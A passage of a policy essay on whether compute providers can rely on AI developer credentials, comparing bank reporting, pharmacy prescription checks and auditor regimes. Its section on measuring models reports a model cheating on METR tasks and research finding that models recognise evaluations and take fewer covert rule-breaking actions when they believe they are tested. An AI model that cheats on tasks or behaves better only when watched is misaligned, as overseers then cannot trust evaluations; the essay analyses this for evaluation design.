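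The two findings are compatible. An inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed crime punishes only the failure to report it. A compute regulator would probably get useful reports more often by inspecting providers than by threatening them with huge fines.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have tried to discourage pointless reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies explained that a bank does not have to report a customer merely for making cash deposits just under $10,000. The bank has to report only if it has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash-reporting rule (FinCEN, 2025).

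They also corrected a long-standing misunderstanding. In 2000 FinCEN had suggested that banks file a new report at least every 90 days if suspicious activity continued. People came to read this as a duty to separately review every customer a bank had reported. FinCEN now said no such duty existed. An AI regulator's informal advice could become an extra duty for compute providers in the same way.

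Banks also don't have to document a decision not to report. A Treasury official had acknowledged the industry's complaint that examiners expected more and more of this paperwork, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). If a bank has to justify only its decisions not to report, filing a report is often easier.

FinCEN proposed a broader reform in April 2026. It accepted that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) adds that examiners would be expected not to replace a bank's reasonable decisions with their own. But Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes that the proposal would not reform the suspicious-activity reports themselves.

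An August 2025 executive order targeted banks that closed customers' accounts over their politics, religion or lawful business. It told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk that could count against a customer, but it did not reduce the cost of monitoring expensive customers.

Closures are particularly frustrating because a bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them. In September 2026 regulators said that banks could discuss possible fraud with a reported customer as long as they did not reveal the report (Jarvis 2026, *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*). A compute law would need such secrecy less often, because a provider can discuss most credential mismatches with the developer.

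### What the reports have found

Defenders of bank reporting can point to real cases. In 2007 a bank reported unusual payments by Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York. Investigators at first suspected corruption, but the payments led them to a prostitution ring, and Spitzer resigned. The bank only had to notice that the payments looked odd, not know what they were for.

Investigators also use the reports routinely. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, and more than 72% said they had used bank-secrecy reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Internal Revenue Service has said that the main suspect was the subject of such a report in about 87% of the criminal cases it recommended for prosecution from 2022 to 2024.

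The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes routine cash reports. Institutions file more than 20 million of those a year, so a report would exist for many suspects anyway. The figure also doesn't show how often a report started a case or changed its outcome. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks that had filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2017. At the median bank, investigators followed up on about 4% of reports. Some of the others may still have been useful, because investigators can search them later without contacting the bank.

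The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Bank reports clearly help solve crimes, but that doesn't show whether a cheaper system with fewer reports would do as well.

### How the bank duties compare with the compute proposals

A credential check for compute resembles customer identification plus a lookup of the customer's registration. When a developer rents chips through a reseller, the reliance rule would let the provider rely on the reseller's checks, but only if a regulator supervised the reseller and the reseller certified its work every year.

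Adding a duty to report visible discrepancies would make the provider's job more like a bank's duty to report large cash transactions than the bank's duty to report suspicious activity. A provider can compare chip-hours with a ceiling, just as a bank can compare a cash deposit with $10,000. Regulators can check afterward whether either comparison was correct.

A fixed limit encourages people to stay just below it. Bank customers do this by splitting up cash deposits, which is called structuring and is a crime at any amount if the purpose is to avoid a report. A compute law could similarly punish a developer for splitting a training run to avoid the threshold, so that the penalty would fall on the company that knew about the plan.

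Substantive review most closely resembles the cannabis guidance, under which banks had to judge for themselves whether a licensed customer, such as a dispensary, was behaving properly, although they did not need scientific expertise to do so.

Banks have no arrangement like the one that would leave compute providers out of enforcement. The 2005 guidance came closest. It let a bank keep an unlicensed customer and left any punishment to the authorities, but the bank still had to report what it found.

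Banks can see the transactions, which gives them a great advantage over compute providers. Money laundering consists of payments, and a bank usually knows the amount, the date and who is on each side. A compute provider often cannot see the workload, so its suspicions about safety would probably be less accurate than a bank's about laundering. Takáts's model suggests that fines work badly when suspicions are inaccurate.

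Providers would also have far fewer customers to report. If they reported all ten frontier training runs in a year, the issuer could investigate every one, so defensive reporting would waste some effort but not overwhelm the issuer. Refusing customers would do more damage. A check casher that loses its bank can approach thousands of others, but a developer that needs 30,000 chips may have only three realistic suppliers, and all three may be equally afraid of the fine.

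## Pharmacies: a licensed prescriber and a second check at the counter

Few bank staff know how to investigate the crimes that banks have to spot, but what pharmacists check is much closer to their own training. US law gives them two kinds of check. For a few drugs, they look up whether a safety program has authorized the sale. For opioid painkillers and other controlled drugs, which the law restricts because people abuse them, they also share responsibility for whether the prescription has a medical purpose. The same pharmacist may do both, so pharmacies allow a fairly direct comparison between checking a credential and exercising judgment.

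| | Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects | Oxycodone, an opioid painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| What the pharmacist checks | Whether the program has authorized this sale | Whether the prescriber may prescribe it, and whether the prescription seems medically legitimate |
| How the pharmacist finds out | A website or phone line that gives a yes or no | The prescription, the patient's history, a call to the prescriber and the pharmacist's own judgment |
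| Typical failures | Outages and delays, and pregnancies among patients the program approved | Filling prescriptions for drug dealers and addicts, or refusing genuine patients |

### The prescriber's registration

Anyone who prescribes a controlled drug needs permission from a state and, unless exempt, a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must register too, so that the agency knows every company or person lawfully handling the drug.

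The prescriber's DEA registration number has two letters and seven digits, and the last digit is a check on the others. For 1234563, the pharmacist adds the first, third and fifth digits (1 + 3 + 5 = 9), then adds twice the sum of the second, fourth and sixth (2 × 12 = 24). The total, 33, ends in the same digit as the registration number. This catches typing errors, but a forger can do the same sum, so looking the number up in the DEA's records is a better check.

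Even a genuine registration shows that the doctor may prescribe oxycodone, but not that this patient needs 120 tablets of it. An AI developer licence would have the same limit, because it would cover the company rather than the particular training run.

### Authorization before each sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires safety programs for some drugs with serious risks. One of the simplest covers Caprelsa, a thyroid cancer drug. According to the FDA, a pharmacy can dispense the drug only if the prescriber has enrolled in the program, and it must verify this each time.

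The program for isotretinoin, called iPLEDGE, checks the patient as well. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes its original design, which for a woman who could become pregnant worked like this:

1. The prescriber, patient, pharmacy and wholesaler all register in one database.
2. Before treatment, the prescriber enters two negative pregnancy tests and the two forms of contraception the patient has agreed to use.
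3. Every month, the prescriber enters a new negative test, and the prescriber and patient separately enter her forms of contraception. Their answers must match.
4. The pharmacist asks the program for an authorization. Pharmacy Technician's Letter's *Get Ready for iPLEDGE Updates* explains that this confirms that the prescriber and patient have registered and that they have met the pregnancy-prevention requirements.
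5. The patient collects the drug within a set period. If she misses it, she has to go through some of the steps again.

The pharmacist receives only the answer and doesn't have to interpret a pregnancy test or judge whether the contraception is suitable. A compute provider would likewise receive only the answer from the compute register.

*Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 pregnancies under the program between 2006 and 2017. The annual rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%. A pharmacist could have obtained a valid authorization for every one of these patients, because a patient can truthfully report that she uses contraception and forget to use it the next month.

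It is unclear whether iPLEDGE improved on SMART, the program it replaced. Under SMART, doctors put a yellow sticker on the prescription to show that the patient had met the requirements. Replacing stickers with a central database, much like replacing a paper licence with a register, should make forgery harder. But the 2025 paper on the European program says that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce the number of pregnancies exposed to the drug. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* says that it did, citing a study of 9,912 courses of treatment at a California health system. That study found only 29 exposed pregnancies under the two programs combined. If half the courses had fallen under each program, even a drop from 20 pregnancies to 9 would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The data are too limited to settle the question, but they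 give little reason to think that forged stickers were the main problem.

### When the system fails

Pharmacies could once get iPLEDGE authorizations through the software they use to process insurance claims. *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS*, from the FDA, explains that this route closed on December 13, 2021, when the program moved to a new platform. Pharmacists then had to use the program's website or call center. After the switch, many doctors, pharmacists and patients couldn't log in or get through by phone, so even patients who had met every requirement could go without the drug.

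The FDA responded differently when the program for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, also ran into trouble in late 2021. Clozapine can dangerously lower a patient's white blood cell count, so pharmacies needed an authorization based on blood tests to dispense it. The FDA temporarily let pharmacists dispense it without one, as the American Pharmacists Association reported. The difference makes sense because most patients can wait a few weeks for acne treatment, whereas suddenly stopping clozapine can bring back psychosis. The FDA ended the clozapine program in 2025.

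The rules suggested earlier for register outages make the same distinction between new orders and runs in progress. The FDA had to improvise while patients were running out of tablets, so a compute law should set such rules in advance.

Even when the website works, the requirements cause delays. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* found that the most commonly cited reasons for late or interrupted treatment were iPLEDGE logistics, including computer problems, missed pick-up periods and missed tests. Non-white patients were more likely than white patients to have their treatment interrupted or ended early. The program's rules are the same for everyone but easier to follow for a patient with a flexible job and a reliable internet connection. Similarly, a small AI developer might lose access to a data center over a missed form, while a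 large one could employ someone to keep its credentials up to date.

### Sharing responsibility for a prescription

A prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is responsible for meeting that standard, but under 21 CFR 1306.04(a), "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription" (eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*). A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can face the same penalties as the prescriber. Wisconsin DSPS, the state's licensing department, tells pharmacists to use "sound professional judgment" in deciding whether a prescription is legitimate.

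The doctor is in effect the issuer here, and may also be the wrongdoer. Some doctors run "pill mills", which sell prescriptions to people with no medical need for them. The second check exists because these doctors' registrations can be genuine, and a pharmacist who checked only the registration would fill every prescription they wrote.

Regulators look for several red flags. In its case against Walmart, the Justice Department pointed to dangerous drug combinations, repeated high doses of commonly abused opioids, and repeated requests for early refills. In its case against CVS, it also cited the "trinity", which ConsumerAffairs' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million over opioid prescriptions* describes as an opioid, a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) and a muscle relaxant taken together. Paying in cash and traveling a long way to a pharmacy can also look suspicious.

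Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A patient with advanced cancer may need a very high dose. Someone who asks for an early refill may be going on vacation, and someone who pays cash may have no insurance. The pharmacist can look up earlier prescriptions, question the patient and call the doctor, though a dishonest doctor may lie. The pharmacist can't examine the patient's back or read the scan that led to the prescription.

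Pharmacy chains have used this limit in their defense, arguing in a brief quoted by Legal Newsline that a pharmacist with a prescription that looks valid can't be expected to second-guess the doctor or interrogate the patient. The argument is fair for one unusual prescription, but much weaker when hundreds of patients of the same doctor bring in prescriptions for the same three drugs, because a pharmacist can see that something is wrong without examining any of them.

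### What the opioid cases showed

The Justice Department has brought these cases since at least 2015, when DEA's *United States Reaches $22 Million Settlement Agreement With CVS* announced a settlement over prescriptions filled at two stores in Sanford, Florida. The later cases covered whole chains.

The allegations against Walmart are the most relevant to compute providers, because they describe a company whose employees noticed the problem. According to DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026), Walmart pharmacists reported suspected pill mills to head office, including on thousands of forms recording prescriptions they had refused to fill. The government alleged that the compliance team knew about these doctors but Walmart kept filling their prescriptions. One compliance director wrote that driving sales would be "a far better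 use" of managers' time than analyzing the forms.

If that is true, the pharmacists judged well and the company ignored them. A compute provider reluctant to lose a big customer could likewise ignore its engineers' reports, and training more engineers would not fix that.

The government also blamed CVS's management, alleging that thin staffing, performance targets and bonus policies led pharmacists to rush prescriptions without confirming that they were legitimate. CVS agreed in October 2026 to pay $315 million but strongly disputed the claims and admitted no wrongdoing. It had earlier complained that the government was holding its pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice", according to KSAT's *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026). Walgreens had settled in April 2025 for $300 million, and possibly $50 million more, over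 allegations that it filled millions of invalid prescriptions.

Walmart paid much less, settling for $50 million without admitting liability. The Business Times' *Walmart settles US government's opioid lawsuit, which sought billions, for US$50 million* reports that Walmart called the amount "immaterial" and had earned $11.7 billion in the previous six months. At that rate, the settlement cost it less than one day's profit. The government had alleged thousands of unlawful prescriptions. CBS News' *Walmart settles Justice Department lawsuit over unlawfully dispensing opioids* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $67,627 for each one, so $50 million would cover only about 740.

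One reason for the small settlement may be that the government had lost two of its four claims in 2024. U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *United States of America v. Walmart Inc* (2024) explains why:

- **Paperwork on red flags.** The government said pharmacists had failed to identify, resolve and document red flags. The judge replied that the statute's penalties applied to dispensing without a prescription. A pharmacist who resolved a red flag and didn't write it down had not done that.
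- **Suspicious orders.** Walmart had also been a wholesaler to its own pharmacies, and the government said it had failed to report unusually large or frequent orders. A regulation required such reports at the time, but the statute did not, so the judge held that no civil penalty applied. Congress added the duty to the statute in 2018.

A compute law that left its reporting duty to later regulations could have the same gap, and the legislature would discover it only after an attempt to impose a fine.

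The judge allowed the government to proceed with a claim that Walmart's compliance staff knew certain prescriptions were invalid while the pharmacists who filled them did not. Walmart argued that it was liable only if the same employee both knew a prescription was invalid and filled it. The judge described an earlier appeals court decision that rejected this argument in a fraud case, because companies would otherwise set up offices to sign certifications and keep the staff there ignorant. That reasoning also applies to a compute provider with a separate compliance unit. If the law counted only what the unit knew, the sales team could learn that a customer was cheating and not tell the unit.

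In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove guilty knowledge, not just a breach of professional standards, to convict a doctor of unlawful prescribing. Walmart said the ruling should end the civil case against it, while the Justice Department considered the ruling consistent with its case. Because the case settled, the courts will not decide in it how many red flags a pharmacist can ignore before a judge will infer knowledge.

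### The verdict that did not last

The main jury verdict against the chains came in November 2021, when a federal jury found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had helped cause a public nuisance in two Ohio counties, Lake and Trumbull, by contributing to an oversupply of pain pills. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. A judge ordered the chains to pay $650.9 million. Fierce Healthcare's *Federal appeals court axes $650M opioid judgment against CVS, Walmart and Walgreens* reports that Ohio's Supreme Court ruled 5–2 in December 2024 that a state law barred the counties' nuisance claims. On January 31, 2025, the federal appeals court threw out the judgment and the accompanying injunction.

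The appeals court reversed the judgment because of the kind of lawsuit the counties had brought. It did not find that the pharmacies had handled the red flags properly. Other plaintiffs have lost on similar technical grounds. In May 2026 a Florida judge ruled against hospitals that had sued the three chains under a state racketeering law, because the hospitals' injuries were indirect (Bolado (2026), in *Pharmacies Beat Fla. Hospitals' Opioids Suit*).

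Walmart nevertheless agreed in 2022 to pay $3.1 billion to state and local governments, and CVS and Walgreens each agreed to pay more. But these settlements are weak evidence of what happened in the stores, because a company may settle to avoid a trial even if it thinks it would win. Internal documents such as the Walmart director's email are better evidence, though the public mostly sees the ones the government chose to quote.

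The new settlements at least deal with the problem described in the cases. Walmart and CVS must set up hotlines for reporting illegal dispensing, monitor patterns across their pharmacies and create a process for evaluating suspicious prescribers. A single pharmacist might see only four of a doctor's patients, while the company can see that the doctor has sent 4,000 to its stores.

### Patients the pharmacies turned away

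Buprenorphine treats opioid addiction and reduces deaths from overdose. It is also an opioid and a controlled drug, so pharmacists have the same responsibility for a buprenorphine prescription as for an oxycodone prescription. Doctors needed a special federal waiver to prescribe it for addiction until Congress abolished the requirement at the end of 2022, but patients still need a pharmacy that will fill the prescription.

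Many pharmacies don't stock buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. *Availability of medications for opioid use disorder in outpatient and inpatient pharmacies* surveyed 200 pharmacies in South Florida, telephoned in random order, and found that only 38% had any. *Barriers to Buprenorphine Dispensing by Medicaid-Participating Community Retail Pharmacies* used insurance claims from six states and found a higher share, but among pharmacies that dispensed other opioids and so already handled controlled drugs. Of these, 72.0% to 80.4% also dispensed buprenorphine between 2016 and 2019.

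Availability has improved since. According to *Buprenorphine Dispensed by Pharmacies and Administered in Emergency Departments*, the share of pharmacies dispensing buprenorphine every month rose from 64.8% to 72.4% in urban counties and from 64.9% to 80.0% in rural ones between 2019 and 2025. A pharmacy that had no customers for the drug in one month would count as not supplying it, so the remaining pharmacies were not all refusing to dispense it. Some may also have decided they couldn't make money on it.

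In *Prescription denied*, an audit in Fresno, California, callers tried 95 listings in a directory of pharmacies for patients on Medi-Cal, the state's insurance program for people with low incomes. At 46 (48.4%), the pharmacy refused to dispense controlled drugs to new Medi-Cal patients. The refusals applied to controlled drugs in general, not buprenorphine alone, and Fresno may be unusual. The answer also depended on who called. When the researchers called CVS branches on a line meant for medical providers, 19 of 22 said they would fill the prescription.

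Pharmacists' reasons for refusing to dispense buprenorphine are very similar to the red flags for opioid abuse. In *Rural community pharmacist willingness to dispense Suboxone®*, a study of a common buprenorphine medicine, callers presented 15 Appalachian pharmacies with three scenarios: a patient new to the pharmacy, one from another state, and one who also wanted syringes. The researchers chose these because local pharmacists had given them as common reasons for not dispensing the drug. But a person starting addiction treatment will often be new to the pharmacy, may have traveled a long way to find a doctor, and may well need clean syringes.

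Wholesalers make the shortage worse. They must watch for suspicious orders, and many limit how much of a controlled drug a pharmacy can buy. *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* reports on focus groups with 46 pharmacists, most of whom felt they couldn't predict when they would hit a limit. A pharmacist in West Virginia described losing access to all controlled drugs without warning. Others kept their limited supply for regular customers and turned away patients from out of town.

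This is a problem for the middle position on compute. A limit on order size is the kind of numerical trigger that two clerks would apply the same way, yet it still cuts off pharmacies for treating more addicted patients. A clear trigger does not help much if the consequence is automatic and nobody can correct it in time. That is a good reason for the issuer, rather than the supplier, to decide what most discrepancies mean.

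### How one duty produces both mistakes

The break-even calculation used earlier for compute providers also shows how the same penalty can make a pharmacy too careless or too cautious. Suppose it earns $10 on a prescription, an invented figure, and risks a fine of $67,627 if the prescription is invalid. If it expects the government to catch every invalid prescription, refusing pays whenever the chance that the prescription is invalid exceeds

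$10 ÷ $67,627 ≈ 0.015%,

or about 1 in 6,800. Hardly any new patient with an opioid prescription would pass that test. But if the pharmacy expects the government to catch only one invalid prescription in 10,000, its expected fine is less than $7, and it makes money even on prescriptions it knows are invalid.

The calculation fits the evidence fairly well, although real pharmacists care about their patients and their licences, and the law punishes only knowing violations. A company with demanding sales targets and little fear of enforcement fills too many prescriptions, while a nervous pharmacist turns away customers they don't know. Both can happen in the same company. Walmart said in 2020 that its pharmacists had refused hundreds of thousands of opioid prescriptions, and the government sued it that year for filling too many.

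A pharmacy may also be fined for supplying a drug dealer, but it usually owes nothing to a patient who goes into withdrawal because the drug is out of stock.

### Pharmacists know the subject

American pharmacists usually spend four years in a professional degree program and pass a licensing exam before they can fill prescriptions on their own. They know what a normal dose is and which drugs are dangerous together, even though they may not know whether a patient's back hurts. A compute provider reviewing a safety case would have no comparable training and no agreed standard equivalent to a normal dose.

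Pharmacists also get a lot of practice. A pharmacy that fills 200 prescriptions a day, 300 days a year, handles 60,000 a year. Its staff soon learn what local doctors prescribe, so they notice a doctor whose patients all take the same three drugs.

If three providers share ten frontier training runs a year, each will see three or four. A provider could spend weeks on each run, whereas a pharmacist has minutes for each prescription. The extra time would help if the provider knew what to look for, but it would have little chance to learn that from experience. If one run in 100 were unsafe, a provider that saw four a year would encounter an unsafe one about every 25 years, and it might not find out afterward which one it was.

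## Whether anyone can yet issue a credential worth relying on

Pharmacists can fill a prescription without examining the patient because a doctor has already done so. A compute provider that checks a credential relies on the issuer in the same way. The check only moves the competence gap to the issuer, who has to judge whether the developer has met its safety duties. In late 2026, no regulator in the United States, the EU or the UK grants an approval that a provider could look up before filling the 30,000-chip order. Several bodies already examine developers or will start to by 2029, but few of them have to decide whether a model is safe.

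### Following a plan and being safe

Suppose the developer's published safety plan promises to give every new model a written virology test and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. The latest model scores 55%, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. An auditor can confirm from the test records that the developer complied with its plan. The audit doesn't establish whether the plan is adequate, because a model that scores 55% might still be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer could pass every audit with a dangerous model, or fail one with a harmless model because a manager forgot to sign a form.

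Illinois will be the first state to require an audit of this kind. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A start-up could therefore place the order in the example without ever being audited.

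The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version sent from one chamber to the other, lists what the auditor must report, chiefly whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, model theft, and the company's internal use of the model, but lets the developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards.

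The auditor also describes any material deviations and the reasons for them. A provider would have to decide whether three deviations with plausible explanations, for example, amount to a pass. The act doesn't settle this because no permission depends on the report. An audit becomes a credential only when a legislature or regulator decides which results pass.

### California's two laws

California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under one of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), only registered auditors may audit the controls that state law requires for AI systems, starting in January 2029. To register, an auditor submits its business details, any certifications it holds, the standards it uses and a self-description of up to 500 words. The law requires auditors to assign competent staff but doesn't make them pass a test first. The state must also publish a notice that registration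 is not an endorsement. A compute provider could confirm an auditor's registration number in seconds, but it would learn very little about the auditor's skill.

The law is more useful on what the audit report must contain. The auditor must list anything in the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any important gaps in its evidence or access. An issuer relying on the report could then see what the auditor had not examined.

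The second law, SB 813, is more concerned with expertise. It creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that a state agency has recognized as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. No developer has to hire one of these organizations, and the law disclaims any state endorsement of a model. If someone sues a developer, an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

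The bill was originally much closer to a safety credential. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had private organizations certify models as safe and decertify those that fell short. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, had two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and another for safety practices well beyond them. The final law contains none of these provisions. Legislators may have doubted that anyone could certify a model, or objected to shielding developers from lawsuits. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the result as a voluntary and flexible framework.

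### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would assess compliance separately from adequacy. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, only these developers would face a review of whether their safety practices are adequate.

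Even a verifier's approval would not mean that a model is safe. The bill calls risk mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Take a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the verifier should approve it if the chance of disaster is below

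$50 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 5%.

A model with a 3% chance of causing the disaster would pass, though few people would call it safe. The verifier would also have to distinguish a 3% chance from an 8% chance, which no current test of AI models can do.

The Commerce Department would have to judge the verifiers. Before granting a licence, an official, advised by expert panels on particular risks, would have to find every element of the applicant's plan adequate. The competence gap would therefore move again, from the verifier to the official. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that an earlier draft gave the job of judging verifiers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing institute. The July bill gives it to a new under secretary. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the result will be an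 "unprepared, underpowered office".

The bill may not pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. After the election, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported bipartisan interest in frontier safety bills but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

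Other federal proposals would produce different findings. The Energy Department tests in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be standardized and sometimes classified, according to Biometric Update, but a developer that took part would not necessarily have passed. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting government auditors test products and making developers prove that they take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would not be certifying anything by giving no warning of imminent danger.

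### The government institutes

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of any body now operating. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from developers of the most powerful models, evaluate those models itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before training or releasing a general-purpose model, so a developer that has passed every inquiry still has no certificate to show a compute provider.

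CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with developers and have no power to license them. The UK institute does not certify models as safe. The federal reviews created in June 2026 are also voluntary. In September, six companies promised the White House independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the promise.

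| Who examines the developer | Legal position in late 2026 | What a good result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can investigate, restrict and fine | It has found no breach, or has not looked |
| US and UK institutes | Test by agreement | Their tests found no serious problem in the version they received |
| Illinois auditors | Required from 2028 | The developer substantially followed the law and its own framework |
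| Registered auditors in California | Registry due by 2029 | The controls that state law requires are in place |
| Verification organizations in California | Voluntary, with criteria due by 2028 | Whatever the developer hired them to assess |
| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |

### How well specialists can measure a model

A change in the law could let any of these bodies issue credentials, but it could not make their tests more accurate. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted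 cheating as success.

METR did not treat these figures as robust. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, the scoring method would determine whether this model needed them. Both ways of scoring are defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task as intended, but someone worried about a cyberattack may not care whether the model follows the rules. The issuer would have to choose a scoring method in advance and explain why it suits the risk in question.

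Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Shown one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found evidence that believing they are being tested makes models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

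That could make a test misleading. If a model misbehaves on 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the 2% figure without correcting it.

Even without this problem, a clean test result does not rule out rare failures. Testers who try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model, and never succeed, can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. If the public makes a million similar attempts, as many as 10,000 could succeed.

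In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance based on how much an audit can establish. These range from short audits of a single system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A credential could state its level so that nobody mistakes a few weeks of testing for verification that would withstand deception.

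### The Nimrod safety case

Better tests would not help if reviewers failed to do their work. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, commissioned by the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

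Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. BAE had presented the work as complete although about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ approved it without reading BAE's reports. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel near a hot-air duct and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

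The checks missed in this case required no new science. The reviewers could have read the reports, and a clerk with no knowledge of aircraft could have seen that 70% of the hazards were unresolved. An issuer of AI credentials could therefore publish the number of open objections with each credential and require its reviewers to record which documents they read. These steps would not reveal a hazard nobody had thought of, but they would make it harder to approve an unfinished safety case.

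### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system and design file, which allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it before the inspectors arrived. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after an unusual number of implants ruptured. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

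The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty under the rules at the time to make surprise inspections, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a product might not comply. TÜV could therefore follow the rules and still certify a product it had never tested. The EU has since made surprise inspections compulsory for medical devices.

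An AI developer could deceive an issuer in a similar way, by submitting a safer version of its model for testing or leaving out bad results. Patients' lawyers argued that TÜV could have caught PIP by comparing how much medical gel the company bought with how many implants it made. A compute provider could help an issuer make a similar comparison. If the developer told the issuer that it had used 50 million chip-hours but the provider had billed it for 72 million, the issuer could ask what the other 22 million were for.

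### Who pays the evaluator

PIP chose and paid TÜV. Under the Illinois law, the California laws and Anthropic's draft, developers would likewise pay their auditors or evaluators. The Illinois law and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, but an auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. An auditor with only three clients could lose a third of its income if one left.

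The prospect of a job with the developer creates a similar conflict. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters, the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An evaluator could therefore finish a favorable report and apply to the developer a few days later.

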